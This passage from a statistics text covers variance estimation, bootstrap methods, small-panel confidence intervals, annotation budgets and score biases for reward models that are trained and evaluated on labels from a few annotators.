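The formula can give a negative result because of the minus sign. Suppose there are two annotators and two items, and the model agrees with the first annotator only on the first item and with the second annotator only on the second. Both annotators average 0.5, and so do both items, so MS_A and MS_I are zero. MS_E is 1, and the estimated variance is −1/4.

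A bootstrap can't reproduce that. Once the draw is made, the new average is a fixed weighted sum of the original scores. The bootstrap variance is an average of squared deviations of such sums, so it is never negative. McCullagh shows that the difficulty also applies to large tables, because every estimate in this class that converges to the correct variance for all values of σ²_A, σ²_B and σ²_E must sometimes be negative. Treating rows or columns unequally doesn't help, because averaging a never-negative estimate over all orderings of the rows and columns would produce a symmetric one that is also never negative.

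The proof assumes that the rule for drawing labels doesn't depend on the scores. McCullagh also considered a rule that does depend on them. It chooses at random between resampling labels and resampling rows and columns, with a probability calculated from the data. He thought this rule was very unlikely to work but could not prove that it fails.

The pigeonhole bootstrap is still usable in practice despite the theorem. The relative error of its variance estimate shrinks to zero as the numbers of annotators and items grow, provided that annotators or items have some effect of their own. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, prove that its intervals then have the right coverage in large samples. Their proof doesn't cover the case where agreement depends only on the combination of annotator and item, which could arise with preferences.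 This may happen if some annotators like long responses, others like short ones, and the model picks the longer response on half of the items. Every annotator and every item then has the same average agreement, and the estimate may not follow a normal distribution even in a large dataset.

For a plain average over a complete table, a team can skip resampling and use the unbiased formula. McCullagh suggests replacing MS_A − MS_E or MS_I − MS_E with zero if it is negative, which keeps the total positive. Davezies and colleagues recommend a simpler estimate that adds the variance clustered by annotator to the variance clustered by item. It also works for incomplete tables, and in version B it typically gives 5.6 points. The bootstrap is more useful for measures such as the AUC, which have no simple variance formula for crossed data.

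### Refitting the model on each resample

The schemes so far keep the reward model fixed and resample its test scores, so they measure how much the result would change with a different test set. If the team trained the model on the same 400 labels, a different panel would also have produced a different model. To include that variation, the team has to resample the training data, train a new model on each resample, and measure how much the models differ.

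Humphrey and Swingley do this for regression. They draw whole subjects with all their observations, refit the regression each time, and use the spread of the coefficients as the standard error. The proof by Davezies and colleagues also covers refitted models with a fixed number of coefficients, such as a logistic regression. This should include a Bradley–Terry model that scores responses with a few fixed features, but the proof doesn't extend to a fine-tuned language model with billions of weights.

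Thousands of fine-tuning runs usually cost too much, but Owen suggests that even five or ten resamples can show which features of a complicated analysis are stable. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter of its value, but that is accurate enough to show, for instance, that the model's accuracy on a separate test set varies by ten points depending on who is on the panel.

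Refitting also creates a new kind of leakage. If the team draws 400 labels with replacement and runs ten-fold cross-validation on the resample, about 59% of the held-out labels will have an identical copy in the training folds. If the labels were coin flips and the model memorised them, it would score about 80% (59% plus half of the remaining 41%), although its true accuracy is 50%. Testing on the original 400 labels has the same problem, because an average resample contains 63% of them.

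One solution is to assign every label to a fold before resampling and keep all of its copies there. Another is to use random weights instead of copies. Owen and Eckles give every annotator and every item an independent random weight with an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and weight each observation by the product of the two. In training a reward model, the log loss on each label would be multiplied by this weight:

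loss = −Σ W_a W_i log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)).

Every label then appears only once, so no label can have copies on both sides of a split. The choice of weights makes little difference to the variance estimate. Exponential weights are never zero, so every annotator keeps some influence on every model. Owen and Eckles calculated that weights of 0 or 2 with equal probability give the most stable estimates in the simpler case of independent weights on single observations, but these weights remove about half of the annotators and half of the items each time.

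### Out-of-bag error and the .632 estimators

The labels that a resample misses can serve as its test set. Statisticians call them out-of-bag labels. For each label i, let B₋ᵢ be the resamples that don't contain it, and let ŷ_b be the model trained on resample b. The out-of-bag error is

E_oob = (1/n) Σᵢ [average of L(yᵢ, ŷ_b(xᵢ)) over the resamples b in B₋ᵢ].

Each model is tested on labels it has not seen, but it learns from only about 253 distinct labels instead of 400. If the duplicates add no information, the hypothetical learning curve from the section on cross-validation gives an error of 31.3% instead of 30%. The out-of-bag error is therefore 1.3 points too high in this example, while the error on the training labels, E_train, is usually too low.

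Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, proposed combining the two:

E_.632 = 0.368 × E_train + 0.632 × E_oob.

The weight of 0.632 is 1 − 1/e, the expected share of the original labels that appear at least once in a large resample. If the training error is 10% and the out-of-bag error is 32%, the estimate is 23.9%.

The .632 estimator fails for models that can memorise their training data, as a fine-tuned language model can. With coin-flip labels, such a model has a training error of zero and an out-of-bag error of 50%. The estimator combines these into an error of 31.6%, which makes a useless model look reasonably accurate.

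Efron and Robert Tibshirani later designed the .632+ estimator to deal with this. It first calculates the no-information error γ, the error the model would have if its predictions were unrelated to the labels. If a share p of the labels is positive and a share q of the predictions is positive, then γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The next step measures overfitting on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = (E_oob − E_train)/(γ − E_train).

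(Values outside this range are set to 0 or 1.) The estimator then gives the out-of-bag error a weight of

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R)

and the training error a weight of 1 − w. Without overfitting, w is 0.632 as before. For the memorised coin flips, R is 1, so w is 1 and the estimate is the correct 50%. In the less extreme example, with errors of 10% and 32% and a γ of 50%, R is 0.55 and w is 0.79, which gives an estimate of 27.4%.

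Neither estimator corrects for clusters. If the team resamples single labels in version B, practically every out-of-bag label belongs to an annotator and an item that also appear in the training data, as with a random split. The team therefore has to leave out whole clusters. To estimate accuracy on new annotators and new items, it resamples both, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap, trains on the labels that the drawn annotators gave to the drawn items, and tests only on labels whose annotator and item were both left out. An average resample of version B has 6.5 distinct annotators and 25.5 distinct items. That leaves about 166 distinct labels for training and 51 for testing. The other 183 share an annotator or an item with the training data and go unused. Ten-by-ten cross-validation trains on 324 labels, so this out-of-bag error will overstate the final model's error by more than cross-validation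 does.

Out-of-bag evaluation on resampled annotators is less sensitive to an exactly balanced panel than leaving out one annotator at a time. In the earlier example of five strict and five lenient annotators, leaving out one at a time gave an accuracy of 20%, because the training data always had a majority of the type opposite to the annotator left out. When a bootstrap resample misses a given strict annotator, its ten draws come from four strict and five lenient people. Strict annotators still form the majority in 25% of these resamples, and the two types tie in another 23%. The average out-of-bag accuracy is 42%, much closer to the true 50%.

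The .632 estimator would bias that result by adding the training error again. Over randomly recruited panels, the out-of-bag accuracy averages 50% and the training accuracy is 80%, so the combined figure is 0.368 × 80% + 0.632 × 50%, or 61%. The .632+ estimator reduces this bias by giving more weight to the out-of-bag error when the gap between the two errors is wide. But the weight of 0.632 comes from resampling independent labels, and a pigeonhole resample contains only 41% of the distinct labels in version B. The plain out-of-bag error is easier to interpret for crossed data, as long as the team reports that it comes from models trained on fewer labels.

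### Comparing two reward models

When two reward models have been tested on the same labels, the team should use paired resampling, which means drawing one set of annotators and items per round, scoring both models on it, and recording the difference. If an unusually difficult item is drawn three times, it lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. Separate draws for each model would lose this cancellation.

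Suppose two models are tested on version B and give the same answer on 80% of items. On the other 20%, annotators agree with the first model 70% of the time, so the first model is more accurate by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 8 points. If each model's accuracy has a standard error of 5.4 points, treating the two results as independent gives the difference a standard error of √2 × 5.4, or 7.7 points, and the 8-point gap would be weak evidence that the first model is better.

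The paired calculation uses the difference between the two models' scores on each label, which is 1, 0 or −1. Assume that every annotator sides with the first model equally often, and that the items on which the models differ are all equally divisive. The items then contribute 0.0256 to the variance of the differences, and the residual contributes 0.168. The correct standard error is √(0.0256/40 + 0.168/400), or 3.3 points, which is less than half of the unpaired figure. The gap between the models is now about 2.5 standard errors.

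A pigeonhole bootstrap of the same differences would typically give a standard error of 4.2 points, which would reduce the gap to 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold. Subtraction removes most of the variation the two models share, so the residual makes up more of the remaining variance, and the pigeonhole bootstrap overstates the residual variance. Its conservatism can therefore matter more when comparing two models than when evaluating one. With a complete table, applying the unbiased mean-square formula to the differences avoids this problem, though the result is still noisy with ten annotators.

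Pairing also cancels some of the bootstrap's own bias, as Owen found with the Netflix ratings. The average rating was 3.616 on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays, and he tested whether the difference could be due to chance. He drew ten pigeonhole resamples of customers and films and calculated the average for each day of the week in each resample. These daily averages differed systematically from the original ones by an amount that was tiny in absolute terms but large compared with their standard error. The difference between Sunday and Tuesday barely changed, from 0.0206 in the original data to an average of 0.0214 in the resamples. That average was about eight times the standard deviation of the resampled differences, so ten resamples were enough to rule out chance, even after allowing for the 21 possible pairs of days.

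Paired resampling of test scores can show that one trained model is better than another. To compare two training methods, researchers have to retrain both on every resample and test them on the same left-out annotators and items. Otherwise, one method may win only because it suited this particular panel of annotators.

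## Intervals and label budgets with few annotators

A clustered standard error and a cluster bootstrap both use the annotators in the panel to estimate how much annotators vary. This works well with hundreds of annotators, but with ten the intervals are too narrow.

The small bias mentioned earlier is part of the problem. It typically lowers the standard error for version A from 3.9 points to 3.7. Multiplying the estimated variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, removes this bias.

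The larger problem is that the estimated standard error is noisy. With ten annotators, it is typically off by almost a quarter. If the ten happen to be alike, the interval is too short and often misses the true value. Intervals that are too long because the annotators differ a lot can't offset these misses, since most intervals of the right length would have contained the true value anyway.

The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true value if a team ignores both problems. It assumes that every annotator gives the same number of labels and that agreement rates follow a normal distribution.

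| Annotators | Coverage without correction | Quantile that replaces 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 94% | 2.02 |

### Student's t

The simplest correction is in the last column. After removing the bias, the team multiplies the standard error by the quantile of Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 1.96. For version A, the 95% margin is:

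- ±4.5 points if the team treats the labels as independent,
- ±7.7 points with the clustered standard error and 1.96,
- ±8.9 points with the clustered standard error and 2.26.

The best-known proof that this distribution is right when clusters are few requires the correlation within a cluster to fade as the cluster grows (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). Annotator effects don't meet this requirement, because an annotator who is unusually strict on the second label is still strict on the hundredth. But a plain average doesn't need that proof if annotators have equal workloads and their agreement rates are normally distributed. The ten rates are then independent draws from one normal distribution, so the t interval has exactly 95% coverage.

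The interval can still fail if a few people in the population are very unusual. Suppose the model agrees with 90% of potential annotators on 74% of items, and with the other 10% on only 34%. The population average is 70%, and ρ is about 0.07. A random panel of ten includes nobody from the minority 35% of the time. Such a panel averages around 74%, its members have similar agreement rates, and its t interval misses the true 70% about 37% of the time. These panels alone produce 13 misses in every 100 panels drawn, instead of the intended five. No formula applied to the ten annotators' labels can fix this, because those labels contain no information about the missing minority.

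### CR2 and uneven workloads

An annotator who gives a large share of the labels pulls the overall average towards their own agreement rate, so their deviation from that average looks smaller than it should. CR2, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV₂, corrects for this.

Let w_g be annotator g's share of the n labels, and let S_g be the sum of the deviations of that annotator's scores from the overall average. For an average, the three common estimates of the variance are

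CV₁ = (1/n²) × G/(G − 1) × Σ S_g²,

CV₂ = (1/n²) × Σ S_g²/(1 − w_g),

CV₃ = (1/n²) × (G − 1)/G × Σ S_g²/(1 − w_g)².

CV₃ is a jackknife. It measures how far the average moves when the team leaves out each annotator in turn. With equal workloads, every w_g is 1/G and the three formulas give the same number, so CR2 makes no difference in version A.

In the earlier example, in which two annotators gave 120 labels each and eight gave 20 each, the correct standard error is 5.1 points. CV₁ typically gives 4.4, CV₂ 4.9 and CV₃ 5.4. CV₂ would be unbiased if the labels were independent with equal variances, but annotator effects make it slightly too low here. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) reports that jackknife estimates tend to be more reliable than CV₁, especially when clusters are very unequal.

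Nine is also too many degrees of freedom in this example, because two people supply most of the information about how annotators vary. A standard approximation, which treats the variance estimate as a scaled chi-squared variable, gives about two degrees of freedom. The quantile is then about 4.1, and the margin with CV₂ grows to roughly ±20 points.

A better option is to calculate each annotator's agreement rate and give all ten rates equal weight. This lowers the true standard error to 4.3 points, and the t interval with nine degrees of freedom has a margin of about ±9.8 points. The equal-weight average estimates the same quantity as long as busy annotators agree with the model as often as the others do.

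MacKinnon and colleagues also describe a placebo test for checking whether a standard error is believable. In version A, the team could flip a coin for each annotator, compare the agreement rates of the "heads" and "tails" groups, and repeat this many times. About 5% of these meaningless comparisons should look significant, but about 25% will if the team treats the labels as independent. With enough vendors, the team could also flip a coin for each vendor to check whether annotators from the same vendor resemble each other.

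### The wild cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap in the previous section draws annotators with replacement. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every annotator and randomly changes the direction of their deviations. To test whether the true agreement rate could be 60%, for example, the team would:

1. Calculate t, the difference between the observed average and 60%, divided by the clustered standard error.
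2. Calculate how far each score lies from 60%.
3. For each annotator, draw +1 or −1 at random and multiply all of that annotator's deviations by it. Someone with an agreement rate of 75% either stays there or moves to 45%.
4. Recalculate t from the new scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which t is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

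The 95% interval contains every hypothetical rate with a p-value above 0.05. This version is called "restricted" because it measures deviations from the hypothetical rate. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) notes that the unrestricted version, which measures deviations from the observed average, generally works less well.

The method assumes that annotators are independent. With equal workloads and weights of ±1, it becomes a sign-flip test, which is exact if agreement rates are symmetric around the population average, even if they aren't normally distributed. For ten annotators, a computer can check all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs instead of sampling them.

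Five annotators are too few for this test. They give only 32 combinations of signs, and the most extreme one has an equally extreme opposite, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. The test therefore can't exclude any value at the 5% level, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 100%. Webb proposed a set of six possible weights, which gives more distinct p-values but adds no information about the annotators.

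MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely running the restricted version alongside other methods. They limit it to regression models, the simplest of which is an average, so it doesn't directly apply to measures such as the AUC. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) reports that the classic version also tends to perform worse with few clusters and that newer variants are more robust.

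Chacón Sartori and García (2026) compared these methods in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They tested a new way of selecting the evidence that a language model reads before it answers a question. Each of two scientific fields had 200 questions in ten clusters of 20, and each cluster covered one combination of topics. A language model judged which of two answers was better. In one comparison, answers produced with the new selection method won 57.4% of the time. The plain cluster bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.025, the wild cluster bootstrap 0.052 and the exact sign-flip test 0.059.

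The study made four main comparisons, so it set the significance threshold at 0.0125. Two comparisons passed with the plain cluster bootstrap, but only one passed with either of the other two tests. The choice of test therefore changed the conclusion with the same number of clusters as in the running example, although the clusters here were topics rather than annotators.

### The dispute over normal approximations

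Miller argues for simple standard errors, treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an infinite population. By the central limit theorem, the average score of a large sample is then approximately normal, and the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% interval. For related questions, he uses the clustered formula given earlier and recommends reporting the number of clusters. He considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated.

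*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that normal intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) fail with fewer than a few hundred questions. The paper's simulations drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, then generated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 independent questions, the normal 95% intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap also had poor coverage.

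The normal interval fails most visibly when a model gets everything right. If a safety evaluator catches 20 out of 20 harmful responses, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for independent data. One is the Wilson interval:

[θ̂ + z²/2n ± (z/2n)√(4nθ̂(1 − θ̂) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The other method is a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 20 successes in 20 trials, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%.

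For 280 agreements out of 400, the choice between these methods makes little difference. The Wilson interval runs from 65.3% to 74.3%, and the normal interval from 65.5% to 74.5%. Both assume independent labels, so both are about half as wide as they should be in version A. Many of the simulated accuracies were also close to 0 or 1, where the normal approximation is least accurate. The objection therefore matters more when measuring a rare harm or a near-perfect evaluator than a reward model with 70% accuracy.

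Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered intervals also had poor coverage in small datasets with clustered questions. This doesn't contradict Miller's own examples, which were larger, with 250, 588 and 1,045 clusters. The t quantile with 250 clusters is 1.97, close to the normal quantile of 1.96, but ten annotators are far too few to justify using 1.96.

Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian methods for such clustered data. Their comparison leaves out the t interval with G − 1 degrees of freedom and the wild cluster bootstrap, which economists use for this purpose. They do reject t intervals for comparing two models on independent questions, because the intervals become extremely wide in tiny samples and the variance of a yes-or-no score depends on its average. This is less of a problem in version A, where the t interval uses ten averages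 of 40 scores each.

### Multilevel Bayesian models

Their own solution for clustered data is a multilevel model, which treats each annotator's agreement rate as a draw from a population of rates. In their experiments the clusters are groups of related questions, but the same equations can describe annotators:

θ ~ Beta(1, 1), d ~ Gamma(1, 1),

θ_a ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)),

Y_a ~ Binomial(m, θ_a).

θ is the average agreement rate in the population, θ_a is annotator a's own rate, and Y_a is the number of that annotator's m labels that match the model's answers. The number d controls how similar annotators are, with a higher value meaning more similar rates. To fit the model, the team draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the first line and weights each pair by how well it predicts the ten values of Y_a. It then resamples the values of θ according to these weights and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

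The resulting interval includes uncertainty about how much annotators differ, so it needs no separate t correction, and it always stays between 0% and 100%. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tested on clustered data, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because they drew the simulated data from the same distributions that the model assumed, which gives a Bayesian interval the right average coverage by construction. Coverage stayed close to ideal when they tried other distributions for the true accuracy, but they describe no test with a different distribution for d.

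The prior on d matters for annotators because it practically excludes differences between them as small as those in the running example. In this model, the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d), so the example's ρ of 0.05 corresponds to a d of 19. The Gamma(1, 1) prior has a mean of 1, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.5, and it gives a d of 19 or more a probability of about six in a billion.

Data from ten annotators can't fully overcome this assumption. Suppose their agreement rates are 50%, 57.5%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 70%, 75%, 80%, 82.5% and 90%, which is about the spread expected with a ρ of 0.05. The model gives an interval roughly 25 points wide, compared with 18 points for the t interval. A team could instead choose a distribution that puts most of its weight on values of d between 9 and 39, which correspond to the rough range of 0.025 to 0.10 for ρ estimated earlier from MultiPref. The interval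 would be narrower, but it would rely on the team's annotators being similar to MultiPref's.

### Borrowing the correlation from other data

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether results from outside an evaluation can supply the information missing when the evaluation has few clusters. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school maths problem from a template by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu measured a small maths model's accuracy on sets of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from.

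| Templates × problems each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, independent problems | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

With ten templates, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only about half the time. The cluster bootstrap raised this to 85%, which is lower than even the 90% calculated above for ten clusters under ideal conditions.

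Qiu then estimated ρ from pilot data on 15 of the original questions behind the templates and checked coverage on the templates derived from the other 85. The pilot ρ was 0.74, so with ten problems per template the ordinary interval needed to be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8 times as wide. Widening the interval by this factor brought coverage to between 0.93 and 0.98 across the three concentrated designs.

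The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains programming tasks from 12 code repositories. With 40 tasks from two repositories, the cluster bootstrap had coverage of 0.53, while using a ρ borrowed from earlier systems' results gave coverage of about 0.94. With all 40 tasks from one repository, the cluster bootstrap had coverage of zero because it had only one cluster to resample.

The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage was only 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. Qiu suggests that the pilot was too small to estimate this measure's correlation well, or that the simple widening factor leaves out features of the sampling design. A larger pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82, still well below 0.95.

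Qiu studied templates and repositories, so applying the result to annotators is an inference. The variance formula is the same, but a suitable ρ may be harder to find. As shown earlier, the relevant ρ depends on the reward model as well as the people. On SWE-bench, ρ also varied between systems, with 90% of the values between 0.007 and 0.073. A pilot with a different model or a differently trained panel could therefore give a misleading ρ.

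For version A, a borrowed ρ of 0.05 gives a margin of ±7.7 points. This would be enough if the true ρ were accurately known, since the t correction only allows for uncertainty about how much annotators vary. But a ρ of 0.025 gives ±6.3 points and a ρ of 0.10 gives ±9.9, so the t-corrected margin of ±8.9 is safer unless the team has a good pilot.

Qiu's calculations also show that the size of the pool from which annotators are drawn matters. Suppose the ten annotators are a random half of an in-house team of 20, and the result only has to apply to that team. The annotators' part of the variance is then multiplied by 1 − 10/20, and the standard error falls from 3.9 to 3.2 points. Leaving out such terms caused errors of 13% to 35% in Qiu's predictions.

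### How many labels to ask from each annotator

All these corrections make an interval's coverage more accurate, but only more annotators can make the interval much narrower. A team still planning its dataset can choose whether to collect many labels from each of a few annotators or spread the labels across more people.

Let c₁ be the cost of recruiting and training an annotator, and c₂ the cost of one label. With G annotators who each label m different items, the total cost is

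C = G(c₁ + c₂m).

The variance from the earlier section on clustered labels is

Var = (σ²/G) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

A budget of C pays for G = C/(c₁ + c₂m) annotators. Substituting this gives

Var = (σ²/C) × [c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ) + c₂ρm + c₁(1 − ρ)/m].

Only the last two terms depend on m. The third grows with m because more labels per person leave money for fewer people, and the fourth shrinks because each person's rate becomes more precise. Setting the derivative c₂ρ − c₁(1 − ρ)/m² to zero gives the best number of labels per annotator:

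m* = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If recruiting someone costs as much as 50 labels and ρ is 0.05, m* is √(50 × 19), or about 31 labels per person. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a team with twice the money should recruit twice as many people and ask each for the same number of labels.

| Recruiting cost, in labels | ρ = 0.025 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
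| 50 | 44 | 31 | 21 |
| 200 | 88 | 62 | 42 |

A wrong guess about ρ does little harm. If the team plans for ρ = 0.05 but the true value is 0.10, it will ask for 31 labels instead of 21, which increases the standard error by less than 2%.

If recruiting each annotator costs as much as 50 labels, ten annotators with 40 labels each cost as much as 900 labels. The same money pays for 12 annotators with 25 labels each. This reduces the total from 400 labels to 300, but the standard error is still 3.9 points, and the t margin falls slightly, from ±8.9 to ±8.6.

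Spreading 400 labels over more people helps more if recruiting is cheap. Forty annotators with ten labels each give a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.9 for ten annotators with 40 each, and the t margin falls from ±8.9 to ±5.6 points. But if recruiting each annotator costs as much as 50 labels, the larger panel costs the equivalent of 2,400 labels instead of 900. The same 2,400 would also cover 30 annotators with 30 labels each, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points.

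The formula assumes that ρ and label quality stay the same as the panel grows. For a task that needs psychiatrists, the thirtieth recruit may be less qualified than the tenth, or impossible to find.

Miller also shows how to calculate in advance whether a team can answer its question with a given dataset. For the team to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In his example with independent questions, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. With ten annotators, the t distribution raises the multiplier to about 3.15. In the earlier panel, where half of the annotators liked long answers and half liked short ones, the difference between two models had a standard error of 5.5 points, so one model would have to be about 17 points more accurate than the other for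 the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### More items or more annotators per item

The team also has to decide how many annotators should judge each item. Suppose ten annotators give 40 labels each, and K of them judge each item. With the variance shares from the bootstrap section (5% for annotators, 30% for items and 65% for the residual), the standard error is 3.9 points for K = 1, 4.1 for K = 2, 4.7 for K = 5 and 5.4 for K = 10. If the aim is to estimate an average agreement rate with individual labels, it is always better to label a new item than to label the same item again. But collecting two labels per item instead of one raises the standard error by only 0.2 points, and it shows the team where annotators disagree.

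Recent simulations seem to support the opposite conclusion. Two studies from 2026, both summarised in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that adding annotators per item often made model comparisons more reliable than adding items did. One concluded that 1,000 labels in total could be enough if each item had more than ten. However, both studies treated labels on different items as independent.

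*Improving Reproducibility* drops this assumption. It resamples real annotators' labels to create a human reference and two artificial models, one faithful to the annotators and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. It then finds the smallest number of labels needed to detect the difference between the models. In a dataset of social media comments, the annotators within each group had all judged the same batch of 20 comments. Keeping these batches together raised the required number of labels from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for the average error in the predicted share of annotators who chose each label.

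The best number of annotators per item depended on the measure and the dataset. For the comments, one annotator per item gave the best accuracy, but 20 gave the lowest error in predicted shares, since a single label gives little information about how opinion divides on an item. For the DICES conversations, 40 gave the best accuracy and 100 gave the lowest error in predicted shares.

Despite these high numbers, a reward model may not need 40 labels on every item. The artificial models also gave as many answers per item as there were annotators, so a larger K made their output less noisy too. A reward model gives each response only one score, so it would benefit less from a larger K. In the DICES simulation, the same people judged every item, so the only way to add annotators was to add labels per item. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from having more people in total.

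Under the variance formula, if every annotator judges every item and the budget is L labels, the standard error of the average agreement rate is smallest with √(Lσ²_A/σ²_I) annotators. With the shares above and 400 labels, this is about eight, so version B, with ten, is close to the best design of this kind. If annotators and items contributed equally to the variance, the best number would be 20. But if annotators can judge different items, the team can add annotators without repeating every item. With 40 people who each judge a separate set of ten items, the standard error is about half as large as in version B.

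## Biases in reward models trained on few, repeated labels

If a team trains its reward model on few, repeated labels as well as testing it on them, the model's scores are biased in predictable ways. Some biases make the differences between scores too large, and others make them too small.

### Many comparisons from one ranking

Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses into comparisons and shuffled them into one dataset. The reward model trained on this dataset overfitted in a single pass.

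In a ranking of K responses, each response appears in K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. With K between 4 and 9, one shuffled pass over the comparisons updates the model on each response three to eight separate times. This amounts to several passes over the responses, and the team had noticed that its reward models tended to overfit after one pass.

Their solution was to process all the comparisons from a prompt together and average the loss over them:

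loss for one prompt = −[2/(K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)).

Training now makes one update per prompt, and the model has to process each response only once. Ouyang and colleagues report that this change stopped the overfitting and gave much better accuracy and log loss on validation data.

The factor in front of the sum also gives each prompt equal weight. Without it, a ranking of nine responses would have six times the weight of a ranking of four. Equal weighting slightly undervalues the longer ranking, since ranking nine responses takes eight successive choices (the best, then the best of the rest, and so on) and ranking four takes only three.

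Averaging the loss over the pairs in a ranking doesn't add information. A dataset of about 400 comparisons might come from 67 rankings of four responses, or from only 11 rankings of nine. A single ranking also doesn't limit how far apart the scores can get. If an annotator ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, the average loss is 0.21 when neighbouring scores are 1 apart and 0.03 when they are 3 apart, and it keeps falling as the gaps widen.

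### Inflated scores from few comparisons

Scores are also too far apart, on average, when several independent annotators judge the same pair. Suppose 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂. The true score difference is the log-odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If y₁ wins k out of n comparisons, the Bradley–Terry estimate is ln(k/(n − k)). This function curves upwards above 50%, so a lucky sample raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. For a true win rate p, the bias is approximately

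(2p − 1) / (2np(1 − p)).

With ten comparisons, that gives 0.6/3.2, or +0.19. With 40 comparisons it is +0.05.

The approximation ignores a bigger problem, which is that the estimate is infinite in the 11% of samples (0.8¹⁰) where y₁ wins all ten comparisons. Leaving out those samples removes the cases in which y₁ did best, so the remaining estimates average 1.36, slightly below the true value.

A better solution is to add half a win to each side, which gives ln((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5)). Ten wins out of ten then give a score difference of 3.04 instead of infinity, and eight out of ten give 1.22 instead of 1.39. The average estimate over all samples is 1.38, very close to the true value.

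Half a win per side is the simplest case of Firth's penalty, a general correction for small-sample bias. It replaces the log-likelihood with

log L + ½ log det I,

where I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. For a single pair, I is np(1 − p), and the penalty has the same effect as the two half-wins. In a model with several features, the penalty adds a fraction of a win to each side of every comparison, and the additions sum to half the number of coefficients per side. With 400 comparisons and 20 features, that is 0.025 of a win per side on average.

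Firth's penalty only works with fewer coefficients than comparisons. Llama 3 8B, for instance, represents a text internally as 4,096 numbers. A linear reward layer on these numbers can fit practically any 400 comparisons perfectly, even with random labels, and doubling all its weights then lowers the loss further. With more coefficients than comparisons, the determinant in the penalty is zero, so its logarithm is undefined. The scores stay finite only because the team stops training early or penalises large weights.

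Another option is label smoothing, which trains the model as if every label had a small probability ε of being wrong. For a pair with n labels, adding half a win to each side is equivalent to smoothing with ε = 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 4.5% for ten labels.

Inflation doesn't change which response in a pair scores higher, so it doesn't affect accuracy on that pair. It matters when a developer trains a language model to maximise the reward. A response that won all of its few comparisons by luck can score higher than one that won 80 out of 100, and the training will favour whatever features it shares with other responses that won by luck.

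### Shrinkage from pooling annotators

Differences between annotators have the opposite effect. If an annotator likes every response a little more than other people do, the difference cancels in a comparison because it raises both scores equally, but a preference for one kind of response doesn't cancel.

For example, suppose every item offers a cautious and a frank answer to a medical question, and x measures how risky the question is. Annotator a chooses the cautious answer with probability

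σ(α_a + βx).

The intercept α_a is how strongly annotator a leans towards caution, and β is the effect of risk, which is the same for everyone. Half of the annotators have an intercept of 1.5, half have −1.5, and β is 1. When x rises from 0 to 1, the share of cautious choices rises from 82% to 92% in the first group and from 18% to 38% in the second. The pooled share rises from 50% to 65%, an increase of only 0.62 in the log-odds. A model that ignores who gave each label will estimate a β of about 0.62, although each annotator's log-odds rose by 1.

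If the intercepts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the pooled coefficient is approximately

β / √(1 + 0.346σ²).

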